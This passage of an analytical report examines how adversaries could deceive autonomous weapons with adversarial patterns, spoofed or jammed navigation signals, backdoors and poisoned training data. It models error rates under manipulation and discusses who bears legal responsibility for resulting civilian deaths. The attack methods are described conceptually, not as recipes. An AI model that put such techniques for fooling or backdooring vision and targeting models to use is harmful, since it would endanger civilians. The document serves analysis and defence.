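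Even a pattern that worked 99% of the time wouldn't hide a moving vehicle for long. At 30 pictures a second, the software would still detect the vehicle in

30 × 1% = 0.3 pictures a second,

or once every 3.3 seconds on average. That would be enough for well-designed software to track it. Successive pictures are not really independent, though, so the failures would probably come in clusters and leave longer gaps.

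Simple methods sometimes worked better than sophisticated ones. In a test on software that identifies speakers by voice, a sophisticated adversarial attack reduced accuracy from 82% to 70%, while two crude methods of degrading the recording reduced it to 56% and 32%. Defenders can also adapt. Simulated metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar model's average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining the model brought it back to 56%.

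Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks meant to hide objects are less dangerous to the American military than academic research implies. Such attacks require a lot of knowledge and are hard to carry out in the field, and attackers often have cheaper options that don't target AI.

Smith and Ingram (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, take a similar view in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. They write that breaking into an AI system is often more practical than fooling it with a calculated pattern, provided the attacker can get access. They cite the RAND study as evidence that academic attacks may fail in real conditions, so their agreement is not fully independent. They also report that more than 100 malicious models turned up on a public sharing site in early 2024. Those models carried ordinary malware, and Smith and Ingram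 don't link any of them to a weapon.

### Why false targets are a different problem

RAND's reassuring conclusion doesn't cover cases where an autonomous gun misclassifies a bag as a rifle. Zhang and colleagues left false targets for future work because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference.

Some of these reasons for optimism don't apply to false targets because, like the traffic signs described earlier, a false target may have to work only once. If the software mistook an object for a rifle in 1% of pictures, the same rate that would reveal a hidden vehicle, it would detect a false rifle every 3.3 seconds, and a gun that fired on a single detection could kill someone. Retraining the software afterwards would stop the trick from working again but wouldn't help the people the gun had already shot.

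A printed pattern still becomes unreadable with distance, whether it is meant to hide something or to imitate it. In the RAND study's scenario, people also reviewed every detection, so a false target would have wasted their time without causing a strike.

Since 2022, researchers have tested false targets and related deceptions, as in the police car and umbrella experiments described earlier, but they have not publicly tested them on a weapon. Woo and Lee's roof pattern still weakened detection at a height of about 60 metres, twice the height at which RAND's patterns stopped working. However, it was designed to hide a car rather than to imitate something else.

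### A team with a printer, or a simpler attack?

Kwik thinks a small technical team could embarrass a much stronger army with a spoofing attack. The group wouldn't need AI weapons of its own, so even "poor but crafty rebels" can be expected to use such methods, according to the Lieber Institute article. The article also says the turtle massacre could happen with today's technology.

RAND's picture test partly supports Kwik, because an attacker with no inside knowledge did nearly as much damage as one with full knowledge. But in the flights over the Jeep, even full knowledge didn't help once the drone was high enough. The harder problem may be getting a pattern to work outdoors, on a weapon the group cannot practise on.

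A militia or terrorist group that only wants to kill probably has little reason to spoof an autonomous weapon. With explosives and a few commercial drones, it can already kill people in a market, knowing roughly what the attack will do and without waiting for an army to deploy a suitable gun. The case against spoofing is weaker if the group wants to discredit the army, because a bomb in a market may turn people against whoever planted it.

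But there are also simpler ways to discredit an army. As Leys describes, Hamas fired rockets from places such as schools in 2014 to provoke return fire, without having to deceive any software. A group could also publicise a real mistake by an autonomous weapon. For now, the sceptics have the better case on what most groups are likely to do. Kwik's scenario would appeal most to a group that has skilled people, needs local support and faces an army that relies heavily on automated guns.

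### Comparing the three scenarios

None of the attacks below requires a group to take control of the weapon, but some require much more knowledge and precision than others. They are listed roughly from easiest to hardest. Diversion appears twice because making a drone stray is much easier than choosing where it lands.

| Attack | Access | Knowledge | Precision | Known non-state case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
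| Making a drone stray | Within reach of its navigation receiver | Little, if it relies on open satellite signals | Low | Claims about unarmed border drones, but no weapon |
| Making a munition explode early | Close enough to affect its fuze in flight | How that type of fuze senses its target | High in timing, low in place | None |
| Sending a drone to a chosen place | Within reach of its receiver for much of the deception | Its true position and programmed destination | Very high | None |
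| Making a gun fire on civilians with a pattern | In view of its camera, or access to training data for a backdoor | Its target profile and a good substitute for its model | High, since the false label must fall on the intended victims | None |

Making a drone stray is the easiest attack for such a group because the drone doesn't have to end up anywhere in particular. Civilian receivers are especially vulnerable. Todd Humphreys, whose team spoofed the helicopter drone and the yacht, says that the satellite receivers built into aircraft are 15 years out of date, and UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* calls jamming and spoofing them simple. A long-range military drone with inertial navigation is a harder target.

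Early detonation is the best demonstrated of these attacks, but armies and their contractors built the systems that can do it, such as Shortstop. A militia would need suitable equipment and a target fuze that still responds to false signals. It would also have less reason to use this method against civilians, since setting off an incoming shell early mainly protects the people it was aimed at.

Tricking a weapon into firing on civilians comes last partly because the automated guns known to be in use don't fire on people without an operator, so there is little opportunity for it yet. Leys's scenario of a radar on a school roof is an exception, because it requires little technical knowledge and the Harpy already exists.

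A state sponsor could enable a militia to carry out the first two attacks by supplying equipment and trained operators, much as the UN experts say M23 has benefited from Rwanda's jamming and spoofing. Equipment alone would help much less against an automated gun, because the sponsor would also have to find out how the gun's model responds.

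## What does manipulation do to a weapon's reliability?

A weapon that almost never fails in tests can fail many times in one day if an adversary manipulates it. Testers can measure how often a weapon makes mistakes by itself but not how often an adversary will choose to deceive it. If many weapons run the same software, one deception may work on all of them.

The calculations below use invented numbers because no such attack on an autonomous weapon is publicly known. But there is real evidence on how armies react when a weapon loses accuracy, mostly from Ukraine's experience with Russian jamming.

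### Reliability under stated conditions

Reliability is the probability that a weapon works as intended under stated conditions, usually over a stated period of time. Adams's *Reliability*, a short NASA guide, treats a reliability figure as complete only if it comes with the intended function, the time and the conditions. *Part Reliability*, from NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command, refers to "the operating conditions encountered", which may differ from the test conditions.

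A weapon's reliability can depend heavily on the conditions of its use. In May 2024, The Washington Post described confidential Ukrainian assessments of the GBU-39, a small American glide bomb. Nearly 90% of those dropped from aircraft hit their targets, but a version launched from the ground by rocket proved ineffective. Jamming was apparently only part of the reason. William LaPlante, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, also blamed tactical and logistical problems for the failure of an adapted weapon that experts took to be this one.

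An adversary looks for the conditions in which a weapon fails and then creates them, whereas cold, dust and vibration can cause failures but don't respond to the weapon's weaknesses. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) points out that everyone running a nuclear power plant wants it to work safely, while a weapon has enemies who want it to fail. *AI and International Security*, a study by Puscas for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, separates unintended failures of AI from deliberate attacks on it. A deployer can learn little from a low rate of unintended failures about how the weapon will perform under attack.

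### The chance of a wrong engagement

A wrong engagement is an attack on something that is not a valid target. Each time the weapon assesses a person or object, the chance of one is

m × e₁ + (1 − m) × e₀

where m is the chance that someone is manipulating what the weapon senses, e₁ is the error rate under manipulation and e₀ is the ordinary error rate.

A test without an adversary sets m to zero, so it measures only e₀. Testers who play the adversary can estimate e₁, at least for the tricks they think of. But they can't measure m, because the real adversary chooses it. Past experience is a poor guide to m too, since an adversary could leave a gun alone for a year and then deceive it hundreds of times on one market day. The better a trick works, the more reason the adversary has to use it, so a high e₁ will tend to raise m.

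As an illustration, suppose that an automated gun assesses 5,000 people a day and wrongly selects one in a million as a target. That is 0.005 people a day, or one person every 200 days. Then 50 of the 5,000 start carrying a pattern that works 20% of the time. The expected number of wrong selections in a day becomes

5,000 × (1% × 20% + 99% × 0.000001) ≈ 10.

The gun hasn't changed, but its rate of wrong selections is now about 2,000 times higher, almost entirely because of the manipulation. If the manufacturer made the gun ten times more accurate with ordinary passers-by, there would still be about ten wrong selections in total. Even one person carrying the pattern every 40 days would double the original rate.

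The errors may be spread very unevenly around the average of ten a day. If the pattern worked on every carrier in bright sunlight and on none under cloud, and one day in five was sunny, the gun would select 50 people on the sunny day and none on the other four.

Now suppose that a second sensor checks each selection and lets 5% of the errors through. If its mistakes are independent of the camera's, wrong selections fall to

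10 × 5% = 0.5 a day,

or one every two days. If the same pattern also fools the second sensor every time, the number stays at ten. A second camera running the same model would come close to this worst case.

Most real checks would probably fall in between. If the pattern fooled the second sensor half the time and the sensor worked normally otherwise, about five wrong selections a day would remain. That number depends much more on how often one pattern fools both sensors than on how well the second sensor catches ordinary errors. A manufacturer's figure of 95% is of little use if it is based only on ordinary errors.

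### A hundred guns with the same model

If the deployer has 100 such guns, each assessing 5,000 people a day, the numbers grow in proportion. The table assumes that 50 people carry the pattern past every gun.

| Situation | Wrong selections a day, one gun | Wrong selections a day, 100 guns |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Pattern, no second check | 10 | 1,000 |
| Pattern, independent second check | 0.5 | 50 |
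| Pattern that also fools the second check | 10 | 1,000 |

The totals don't show whether the guns fail separately or together. Suppose that a pattern has a 1% chance of fooling any given model. If the 100 guns ran 100 different models with unrelated weaknesses, the pattern would fool one gun on average and would almost certainly not fool all of them. If they all ran the same model, the average would still be one gun, but there would be a 1% chance that the pattern fooled all 100 and a 99% chance that it fooled none.

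The adversary can also keep trying patterns until one works. If the guns share a model, the adversary needs to find only one such pattern. The adversary would still have to get it in front of each gun, so the failures might spread over days rather than start all at once.

Kwik cites a Pentagon assessment that compares this to monoculture, the growing of a single crop, because one weakness can endanger much of the force. Using different software in different weapons would reduce the danger, but Vignard notes in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* that systems from different suppliers may react to one another in unforeseen ways, and that testing how they work together is slow and expensive. Different models may also share weaknesses, as RAND's picture test showed with an attack prepared on a substitute network.

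### Scharre's argument about repeated failures

Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that autonomous weapons carry a different kind of risk from weapons that need a person's approval for each target, even if they make no more mistakes. The argument rests on how much harm a weapon can do before someone stops it, which Scharre calls its damage potential. This depends on the weapon's explosive power, ammunition, speed and range, and on how long people take to notice the failure and respond.

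Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. Suppose they all use the same sensor and software, and the software starts mistaking civilian objects for enemy radars.

- The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar whose location is known or suspected. It has little chance to find a wrong target, and its operators can stop firing more of them.
- The Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to come across a wrong target. It can hit only one, but operators may be unable to recall others already in the air.
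- A hypothetical drone carries several missiles and asks a person to approve each target. One missile might go astray before the person noticed the problem and stopped approving launches.
- A similar drone that needs no approval could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

In the gun example, the gun would make ten wrong selections a day only if nobody intervened. If an operator saw the first shooting and switched the gun off at once, there might be only one or two victims. Without an operator, the gun could continue all day. In a fleet, the number of victims would also depend on whether the deployer switched off the other 99 guns after the first failure.

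Scharre's main real-world example is the Patriot, an American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March, it misidentified a British Tornado as a missile and shot it down, killing the crew. On 2 April, a false missile track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, led a battery to fire an interceptor that hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. The false track was accidental, but an adversary would try to produce the same kind of false reading.

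These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign, or 18%. But with 60 batteries in the field and 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, the Patriots had possibly millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. An error rate that seems tiny for each encounter can therefore kill people. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side, which would mean about 100 such attacks over a million encounters.

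Scharre argues that human control kept the Patriot from making a long series of errors. This is plausible, since the Army put the batteries on standby after a Patriot shot down the first aircraft. But people were still in charge when a Patriot shot down the second aircraft nine days later, so human control only partly limited the damage. The two incidents also had different causes, which made it harder to prevent the second by learning from the first.

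### Soldiers make mistakes too

People also shoot the wrong targets, and false readings can fool them too, as the yacht experiment showed. Scharre accepts that people make mistakes and that automation may do better in normal conditions, but argues that people "tend to be idiosyncratic". Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake, and they can refuse an absurd instruction, such as a radio order to attack their own side.

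Human mistakes aren't always independent, though. Soldiers who receive the same false intelligence report may all attack the same wrong building. An internal Army investigation of the Patriot shootdowns criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question", a weakness many operators can share. If 100 operators approve whatever the same model labels as a target, their individual differences provide little protection.

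A pattern on a bag is unlikely to make 100 human sentries mistake it for a rifle. A sentry who shot a villager by mistake would probably realise it and could warn the others, whereas an autonomous gun that misidentified the bag would also shoot the next villager carrying one like it.

A fair comparison has to include both ordinary errors and manipulation. Suppose that human sentries wrongly select one person in 100,000, ten times the gun's error rate in ordinary conditions. Over 200 days, they would make about ten wrong selections and the gun would make one. A single day with the pattern would add ten to the gun's total, bringing it to 11, slightly more than the sentries'. This assumes that neither the pattern nor any other deception fools the sentries. But if someone stopped the gun after its first mistake that day, its total would be only two.

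Autonomous weapons therefore won't necessarily kill more civilians overall, because soldiers also make mistakes. But that doesn't answer Scharre's point about a weapon that nobody can stop. His point is strongest for weapons with plenty of ammunition and no contact with an operator. It is weaker for a loitering munition, which can explode only once, unless the deployer launches many together. Each of the Russian V2Us without modems, described earlier, could make only one wrong attack, but no one could call back the rest of a group after the first went wrong.

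### When the deployer loses trust

An adversary may only want the deployer to lose faith in a weapon and switch it off. According to Kwik, the deployer may do so because it doubts that using the weapon would still comply with the law of war. Vignard adds that an army might ground a whole class of weapons while it investigates whether a failure came from a malfunction, human error or an attack. One successful deception could therefore take every weapon of that class out of action, at least for a while.

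Ukraine's experience with the Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, shows that armies do give up weapons that lose their accuracy. According to assessments obtained by The Washington Post, more than 50% of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but the rate fell below 10% over the following months as Russia jammed GPS. Two Ukrainian artillery commanders told The New York Times (2024) that the problem had led the military to stop using such weapons. The United States also stopped supplying the shells.

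The exact decline is uncertain, because crews fired far fewer shells later and observers didn't see where many of them landed. The shells also required time-consuming calculations and programming, which crews had little reason to put up with once the shells mostly missed. LaPlante said that soldiers who receive a weapon that fails will "try it three times" and then "just throw it aside."

Ukraine kept using some of the weapons that jamming affected, including guided rockets fired from HIMARS launchers, although jamming could make the rockets miss by 15 metres or more. One official said that crews increasingly used them against less important targets. A deployer may tolerate a less accurate weapon if it has nothing better. People had chosen where all these munitions were aimed, and jamming made them miss. A deployer would probably be quicker to withdraw an autonomous weapon that had begun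 to select civilians as targets.

An adversary who discredits a precise weapon can also endanger civilians, because the deployer may replace it with a less precise one. In January 2024, Ukraine's military command asked its allies for M26 rockets, which have no guidance to jam. These rockets scatter small explosives over a wide area, so they can hit a target even when the shot is imprecise, but in a populated area they put more bystanders at risk than an accurate guided rocket would.

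### How quickly can a deployer repair a weapon?

Fixing weapons affected by jamming in Ukraine has taken from a few months to most of a year. Ukraine introduced JDAMs, satellite-guided bombs dropped from aircraft, in February 2023. Within weeks, jamming was making some miss by between 20 metres and 1.2 kilometres, according to The Washington Post. Improved guidance systems arrived in May. Russia then stepped up its countermeasures, and the hit rate fell to its lowest point in July, although it was above 60% for much of the year.

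The ground-launched GBU-39 took longer to fix. It entered service in early 2024, and Ukraine soon withdrew it, according to Euromaidan Press. Reuters' *Ukraine's long-range glide bomb blunted by Russian jamming* (2024) made the jamming problem public in May. Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025) reported in March that an upgraded version was about to return after 19 test firings. The repair included strengthening connections inside the weapon, so a software update alone would not have been enough.

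Nineteen firings is also a small sample. Reuters doesn't give the results, but even 19 hits out of 19 would be consistent with a true hit rate as low as about 85%. Such a test would also cover only the kinds of jamming the testers used.

Software repairs can be faster. A senior American defence official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes provided solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. If the guns share a model, the deployer can send the same correction to all of them. But somebody has to discover the problem first, and with a manipulated gun the first sign may be a death. Vignard cites a 2016 estimate that flaws in ordinary software lasted ten months on average before someone found and fixed them. That figure includes the time when nobody knew about the flaw, so it doesn't show how long it takes to write a repair.

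An image-recognition model is harder to correct than ordinary software. Instead of rewriting a faulty line, its developers have to collect examples of the adversary's pattern, retrain the model and check that it still recognises everything else. Retraining can work, as it did for RAND's radar model, but it may change the ordinary error rate. To show with 95% confidence that the new rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million encounters without an error. One gun that assesses 5,000 people a day would take 600 days to collect them. Testing on recorded pictures would be much faster, but it wouldn't show how the model responds to the adversary's next pattern.

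The share of time a weapon is vulnerable depends on how quickly the deployer repairs it and how quickly the adversary finds a new trick. If each repair takes 90 days and the adversary then needs 60 days to find a new trick, roughly as with the JDAM, the weapon is vulnerable for 90 days out of every 150, or 60% of the time. Ten-day repairs would reduce that to about 14%. Switching the weapon off during repairs would protect civilians from it, but the adversary would then have forced it out of use, at least temporarily.

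## Who is responsible when a manipulated weapon kills civilians?

An adversary who deliberately makes a weapon kill civilians is responsible for the deaths, even though the weapon belongs to someone else. The deployer can also be responsible if it ignored a weakness it knew about. Lawyers disagree mainly about whether an adversary is responsible when they turn a weapon away from its target without choosing where it ends up. As Kwik notes, no binding rules deal specifically with deceiving AI weapons, so lawyers have to apply more general ones.

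### The rules on attacks

Most of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states. It is part of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict.

The principle of distinction forbids directing attacks at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rules on precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, for example by checking the target, choosing a less dangerous weapon or calling off the attack.

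The treaty defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. A patterned bag or a false signal is not violent in itself, but most lawyers now look at the effects. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, an analysis from a NATO-linked cyber defence centre, gives the example of a cyber operation that cuts off a hospital's electricity. Several states and the ICRC would consider the foreseeable deaths of intensive-care patients when deciding whether the operation was an attack.

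The definition of an attack matters because the proportionality rule and the strictest precautions apply only to attacks. A side that interferes with a weapon without attacking must still take constant care to spare civilians and protect those under its control. Kwik thinks this forbids a deception that will obviously make a weapon go on a rampage in a crowded street. But if the harm to civilians is less obvious, the interfering side wouldn't have to weigh it against its military gain.

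The law of war permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and false signals, unless they break another rule. Perfidy means inviting an enemy to trust in a legal protection, for example by posing as a civilian, in order to betray that trust. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way.

A pattern that makes software label a soldier as Red Cross staff is harder to classify. Kwik leans toward the view that only a person can be deceived in the legal sense, so tricking only the software would not be perfidy. The case for perfidy is stronger if the false label persuades a human operator to hold fire. Kwik also doubts that making a weapon detect imaginary civilians counts as using human shields, because it puts no real civilians in danger.

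### Three views of who becomes the attacker

The *Oslo Manual* (2020) is a set of rules and commentary by legal experts that doesn't bind states. Under Rule 45, whoever takes control of a weapon becomes responsible for its use, to a degree that depends on how much control they have and for how long. A hacker who takes over a drone and flies it into a bus is therefore responsible for attacking the bus.

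The Manual also covers hackers who interfere with a weapon without fully controlling it. As Kwik reads it, there are three cases:

- If the hacker knowingly or intentionally makes the weapon strike a target or type of target of the hacker's choice, the hacker is responsible.
- If the hacker intends the weapon to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately, the hacker is also responsible.
- If the hacker only foresees that the weapon will become indiscriminate, the deployer remains the attacker, although the hacker may have broken the duty of care toward civilians.

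William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, treats some of these situations as parries, which turn violence away from its intended target without directing it at a new one. Boothby argues that someone who parries a missile isn't using it as their own weapon, so the side that fired it remains the attacker. In Articles of War's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), Boothby still finds it difficult to call mere deflection an attack, but calls these thoughts preliminary and says that many cases in between are unclear.

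Kwik would give an attacker's duties to any adversary who could foresee that a deception would cause violent harm. This differs from the Manual's position when the adversary foresees indiscriminate fire but doesn't intend it. Kwik reasons that even a careful deployer may not be able to detect a hidden pattern before the weapon fires. The adversary knows about the deception and can wait until few civilians are nearby.

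Whether a manipulation qualifies as an attack depends on how closely the adversary can predict the result. A backdoor is likely to qualify because the adversary chooses when to trigger it. Poisoning a model that the deployer might use next month is less likely to qualify, since the adversary doesn't know where the weapon will be or who will be near it.

In *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), Maxime Nijs of Ghent University also rejects the parry argument. Nijs argues that foreseeable physical harm is enough to make an act an attack, even if the person causing it doesn't control where it occurs. Jamming explosive drones will foreseeably make some crash, so Nijs treats it as an attack on the drones, which are lawful targets, and counts any civilians killed as incidental casualties.

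This test is more convincing than the parry as a way to protect civilians, because it requires the person who can redirect the danger to think about where it will go. But an adversary who knows little about the weapon can foresee less, so the test may reward ignorance unless it also covers what the adversary should have known.

Under a broad definition of attack, a state can also break the law by diverting a missile to protect civilians. CCDCOE gives the example of a state that discovers its missile is heading for an occupied home and steers it into an empty car park. CCDCOE treats this as a new attack, which is unlawful because the car park is a civilian object, even though the state also has a duty to call off the strike on the home. CCDCOE accepts that this result is undesirable and suggests that a legal defence might solve the problem. Boothby's narrower definition would cause fewer such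 problems for a defender who deflects a missile.

### Four cases

The table shows who would have an attacker's duties toward the people harmed. The Manual's rule is about hacking, so it would apply to printed patterns, false signals and decoys only by analogy.

| Case | Oslo Manual | Boothby's parry | Kwik's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned bags make a gun shoot villagers, as the adversary intended | Adversary | Adversary, since this isn't a parry | Adversary |
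| False signals divert a drone, which falls on a town nobody chose | Deployer | Deployer | Adversary, if the harm was foreseeable |
| A false signal detonates a shell early over a street | Side that fired the shell | Side that fired the shell | Side that sent the signal, if the harm was foreseeable |
| Missiles miss warships using decoys and hit a merchant ship | Side that fired the missiles | Side that fired the missiles | Possibly the side using decoys |

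All three approaches hold the adversary responsible for the turret's shootings in the market scenario. Handing out the bags is unlawful because the adversary is using the turret to attack civilians, which can be a war crime. It is not perfidy, because nobody is pretending to have legal protection.

The approaches give different answers if the adversary only wants to spoil the gun's aim while its fighters cross the fence, but foresees that the gun will then fire wildly toward the market. Under the Manual, the deployer would still be the attacker, and Boothby would probably call the adversary's act a parry. Under Kwik's test, the adversary would have to consider whether the likely deaths were excessive and whether its fighters could cross when the market was closed.

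In Nijs's example, one state sends satellite-guided drones toward another state's military headquarters. The second state jams their navigation, and one drone hits an apartment building. The state that launched the drones hasn't broken the principle of distinction, because it aimed at a military target. Spoofing that only turned the drones away would raise much the same issues as jamming.

If the jamming counts as an attack, it may still be lawful. If it would bring ten drones down over a city, each with a 10% chance of hitting an occupied building, the commander should expect about one such hit. If air defence guns could feasibly stop the drones with less danger to civilians, the commander would have to use them instead.

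Deliberately spoofing the drone so that it flies into homes is unlawful under any of these approaches, and a state can't excuse it by citing its duty to protect its own civilians. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (Van Benthem, 2021) argues that sending a missile back toward the enemy is itself an attack. The paper uses the word "feasible" to reconcile the duty to protect with the duties of an attacker, and CCDCOE explains that an unlawful step is not a feasible way to protect one's own population.

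The legal classification also depends on whose town the drone falls on. CCDCOE reads "against the adversary" to mean that a state can't attack people under its own control in this legal sense. In one of its scenarios, a state deliberately redirects an enemy missile within one of its own neighbourhoods so it can accuse the enemy of a war crime. CCDCOE doesn't classify this as an attack, but finds a clear violation of the right to life under human rights law.

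Nijs's approach partly avoids this gap because it treats the enemy drone as the object of the attack. The jamming side then also has to consider incidental deaths among its own civilians, which matters in practice because a defender usually diverts drones over its own territory.

A defender who uses a device such as Shortstop to set off incoming shells early doesn't choose a new victim, so Boothby's idea of a parry fits well. Under Kwik's test, the defender could still have the same duties as an attacker if the device would foreseeably set off shells above an inhabited street.

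The device works within seconds, which leaves no time to check who is below the burst. The commander would have to consider the danger to civilians when deciding where to place it and when to switch it on. A position that protected the same soldiers but made shells burst over an empty field would be better. But an early burst isn't necessarily worse for civilians, because the shell might have killed more of them at its original target.

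On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets fired Exocet missiles at a group of British ships. Several warships, including HMS Alacrity, launched chaff. According to Think Defence, a British defence blog, the missiles homed in on the chaff cloud, flew through it and then detected the Atlantic Conveyor, a requisitioned container ship. Both missiles hit it. Twelve of the 149 people on board died, nine of them after entering the water.

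The official Board of Inquiry, which Think Defence quotes, found that two missiles hit the rear left side of the ship, 10 to 12 feet above the waterline. This is good evidence for the number of hits but doesn't explain why the missiles turned toward that ship. A sailor on the Alacrity recalled that the chaff confused the missiles, which went past and found the next large object about a mile away. A sailor on another warship wrote in a diary that the chaff worked for a second before the missiles locked on again. Both accounts support the decoy explanation, though neither sailor could know exactly what the missiles had detected.

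The ship was probably a lawful target despite its civilian crew, so the missiles went from one kind of military target to another. The ship had carried Harrier jets to the war and was still loaded with military supplies. Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament, lists three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters among the losses, along with ammunition and aircraft refuelling equipment.

Launching the chaff was close to a pure parry, since the British crews wanted the missiles to miss and had no control over where they went next. Kwik's test is harder to apply. The crews could perhaps foresee that a missile might find another ship, but the ship it found was British, so on CCDCOE's reading they didn't attack it. (Neither Britain nor Argentina had ratified Additional Protocol I at the time, so this is a test of the ideas and not a legal verdict on 1982.)

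A more useful question is whether Britain protected its own people well enough. Think Defence reports that planners decided late to use the ship for general stores, so 600 cluster bombs and other munitions travelled in ordinary containers instead of proper magazines. A survivor later asked why such an important ship had not been better protected.

### When the weapon falls on a third country

A state can also be responsible to another state for a diverted weapon, even if no one committed a crime. Ukrainian drones strayed into the Baltic states' airspace, and Just Security argues that Russia violated those states' sovereignty if its interference caused this. The violation does not depend on Russia's intent or on whose drones they were.

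Just Security also argues that Russia could not call the incursions an unavoidable accident if its own interference contributed to them, and could not rely on necessity or self-defence because its unlawful war on Ukraine led to the drone attacks.

Intent matters more to whether Russia used force against the Baltic states. According to Just Security, an unintended side effect normally wouldn't count as a use of force, but consciously disregarding a known danger might. In Just Security's *Drones Over Europe*, van Benthem and Michael Schmitt find the law unclear on whether intent is required. They warn that a test based only on foreseeable harm could have strange results. Under such a test, Russia might be using force against other countries each time it launched an attack, because it knows that Ukrainian defences sometimes deflect its drones toward them. The same could apply to Ukraine, whose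 drones Russia diverts toward the Baltic.

Van Benthem and Schmitt give the example of a drone that hit an apartment building in Galați, Romania, on 29 May 2026 and injured two people. Romania's president identified it as Russian and suggested that Ukrainian air defences had probably hit it and changed its course. Van Benthem and Schmitt found that no state had accused Russia of an unlawful use of force. They approve of that caution, partly because calling an incident a use of force can have serious consequences, but add that Russia could still owe compensation under other rules.

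### What the deployer still owes

An adversary's violation doesn't release the deployer from its own duties. According to Kwik, the deployer still has to make its weapons resistant to deception, monitor them and intervene when they unexpectedly endanger civilians. These duties are limited to what the deployer could foresee and identify. A deployer who recklessly used unsafe training data would be more clearly at fault than one who took every reasonable step and still missed a sophisticated backdoor.

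Commanders may rely on their army's checks of a weapon but have to watch for signs that someone has compromised it. After one unexplained shooting at the market, a second would be much easier to foresee. If the deployer couldn't find the cause or protect people another way, the duty to take feasible precautions would be a strong reason to withdraw the gun and any others that use the same model. Kwik suggests that releasing badly poisoned weapons could make the deployer responsible for an indiscriminate attack.

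Nijs argues that deployers should also protect weapons against known interference, for example with a second navigation system. CCDCOE considers it reasonable to recognize a similar duty to protect missiles against hacking, but acknowledges that states have not explicitly confirmed it. For now, the duty is based more on legal argument than on what states have said or done.

The deployer's proportionality assessment can also leave out some likely deaths. Nijs says that a state launching drones doesn't have to count civilian deaths caused by enemy jamming, because the jamming is a separate attack. The state only has to recognise that its drones are less likely to reach their target, which reduces the expected military advantage. This follows from Nijs's definition of attack. Under Boothby's definition there is only one attack, so the launching side should presumably count those deaths.

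Kwik warns that legal uncertainty could let both sides deny being the attacker. If each side chose the legal theory that suited it, neither would count the civilians at risk. A deployer sending drones over a heavily jammed city would protect civilians better by considering where the drones might fall, even if the law doesn't clearly require it.

### Proving intent and preserving evidence

Boothby concedes that an adversary's intent will probably be hard to establish. Kwik proposes inferring it from how the deception worked. A backdoor that makes a gun fire on a particular group when someone shows it a preset trigger is strong evidence of a deliberate choice. A general loss of accuracy is much weaker evidence, because the adversary may not have known what the weapon would hit.

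The adversary can remove the pattern used to spoof the weapon soon after the shooting, and the deployer may hold the only useful records. Kwik therefore stresses that deployers should keep proper records and examine their weapons after use. But the deployer has a stake in the findings, since evidence of manipulation could shift the blame to the enemy, while evidence of an ignored warning would leave it with the deployer. Giving outside investigators access would make the findings more credible.

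Even good records may not show who controlled a weapon when two sides were fighting over it. CCDCOE describes a missile that crashes into a neighbourhood while its owner and a hacker are both trying to steer it, and investigators can't tell who had control at the end. The Oslo Manual accepts that it may be impossible to hold either side responsible. CCDCOE, however, argues that a defender bears some responsibility if it could predict that hacking the missile would put its own civilians in greater danger.

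Official secrecy can also delay public scrutiny. The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falklands Conflict* lists a file on the Atlantic Conveyor inquiry that readers can consult at Kew in London. But a file of witness statements remains closed more than four decades after the war, according to The National Archives' *Operation Corporate, Falkland Conflict* (1982).

### Prosecuting members of armed groups

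The rules of distinction and precautions also bind organised armed groups in civil wars. A militia member who deliberately made an autonomous gun shoot villagers could be guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians, which the International Criminal Court can prosecute if it has jurisdiction.

It would be harder to prosecute someone who diverted a drone and foresaw excessive civilian deaths but did not intend them. The court's statute makes a disproportionate attack a war crime in conflicts between states but has no equivalent for civil wars. A militia fighting a civil war could therefore have an attacker's duties under Kwik's test without the court having a crime to charge.

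Domestic criminal law can reach further. Soldiers in a war between states are generally immune from prosecution for lawful acts of war, but rebels in a civil war are not. A state could charge them with murder or computer crimes without deciding whether a patterned bag was an "attack". Prosecutors would still have to find the people who planned the deception and prove what they knew. A market trader who sold the bags without knowing their purpose would not have the intent that murder requires.

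Automation on both sides would make individual guilt even harder to establish. Boothby imagines an automated defence interfering with a weapon that selects its own target, causing the weapon to attack civilians. Boothby asks whether international criminal law could sensibly apply here, since it is unclear whether the perpetrator would be the person who fired the weapon or the one who interfered with it.

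### If the adversary is a terrorist group

Kwik's analysis leaves out terrorist groups. If such a group wants civilians to die, foreseeability matters much less. Kwik treats an adversary who causes a general loss of accuracy as reckless at most, but a group that did the same to a gun beside a crowded square, hoping for a massacre, would be acting deliberately. Within an armed conflict, it could also break the separate ban on violence meant mainly to spread terror among civilians.

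Outside an armed conflict, international humanitarian law wouldn't apply. If a terrorist cell used a spoofing attack to make a border gun kill people in peacetime, prosecutors would use ordinary criminal law, and human rights law would govern the state's decision to install the gun.

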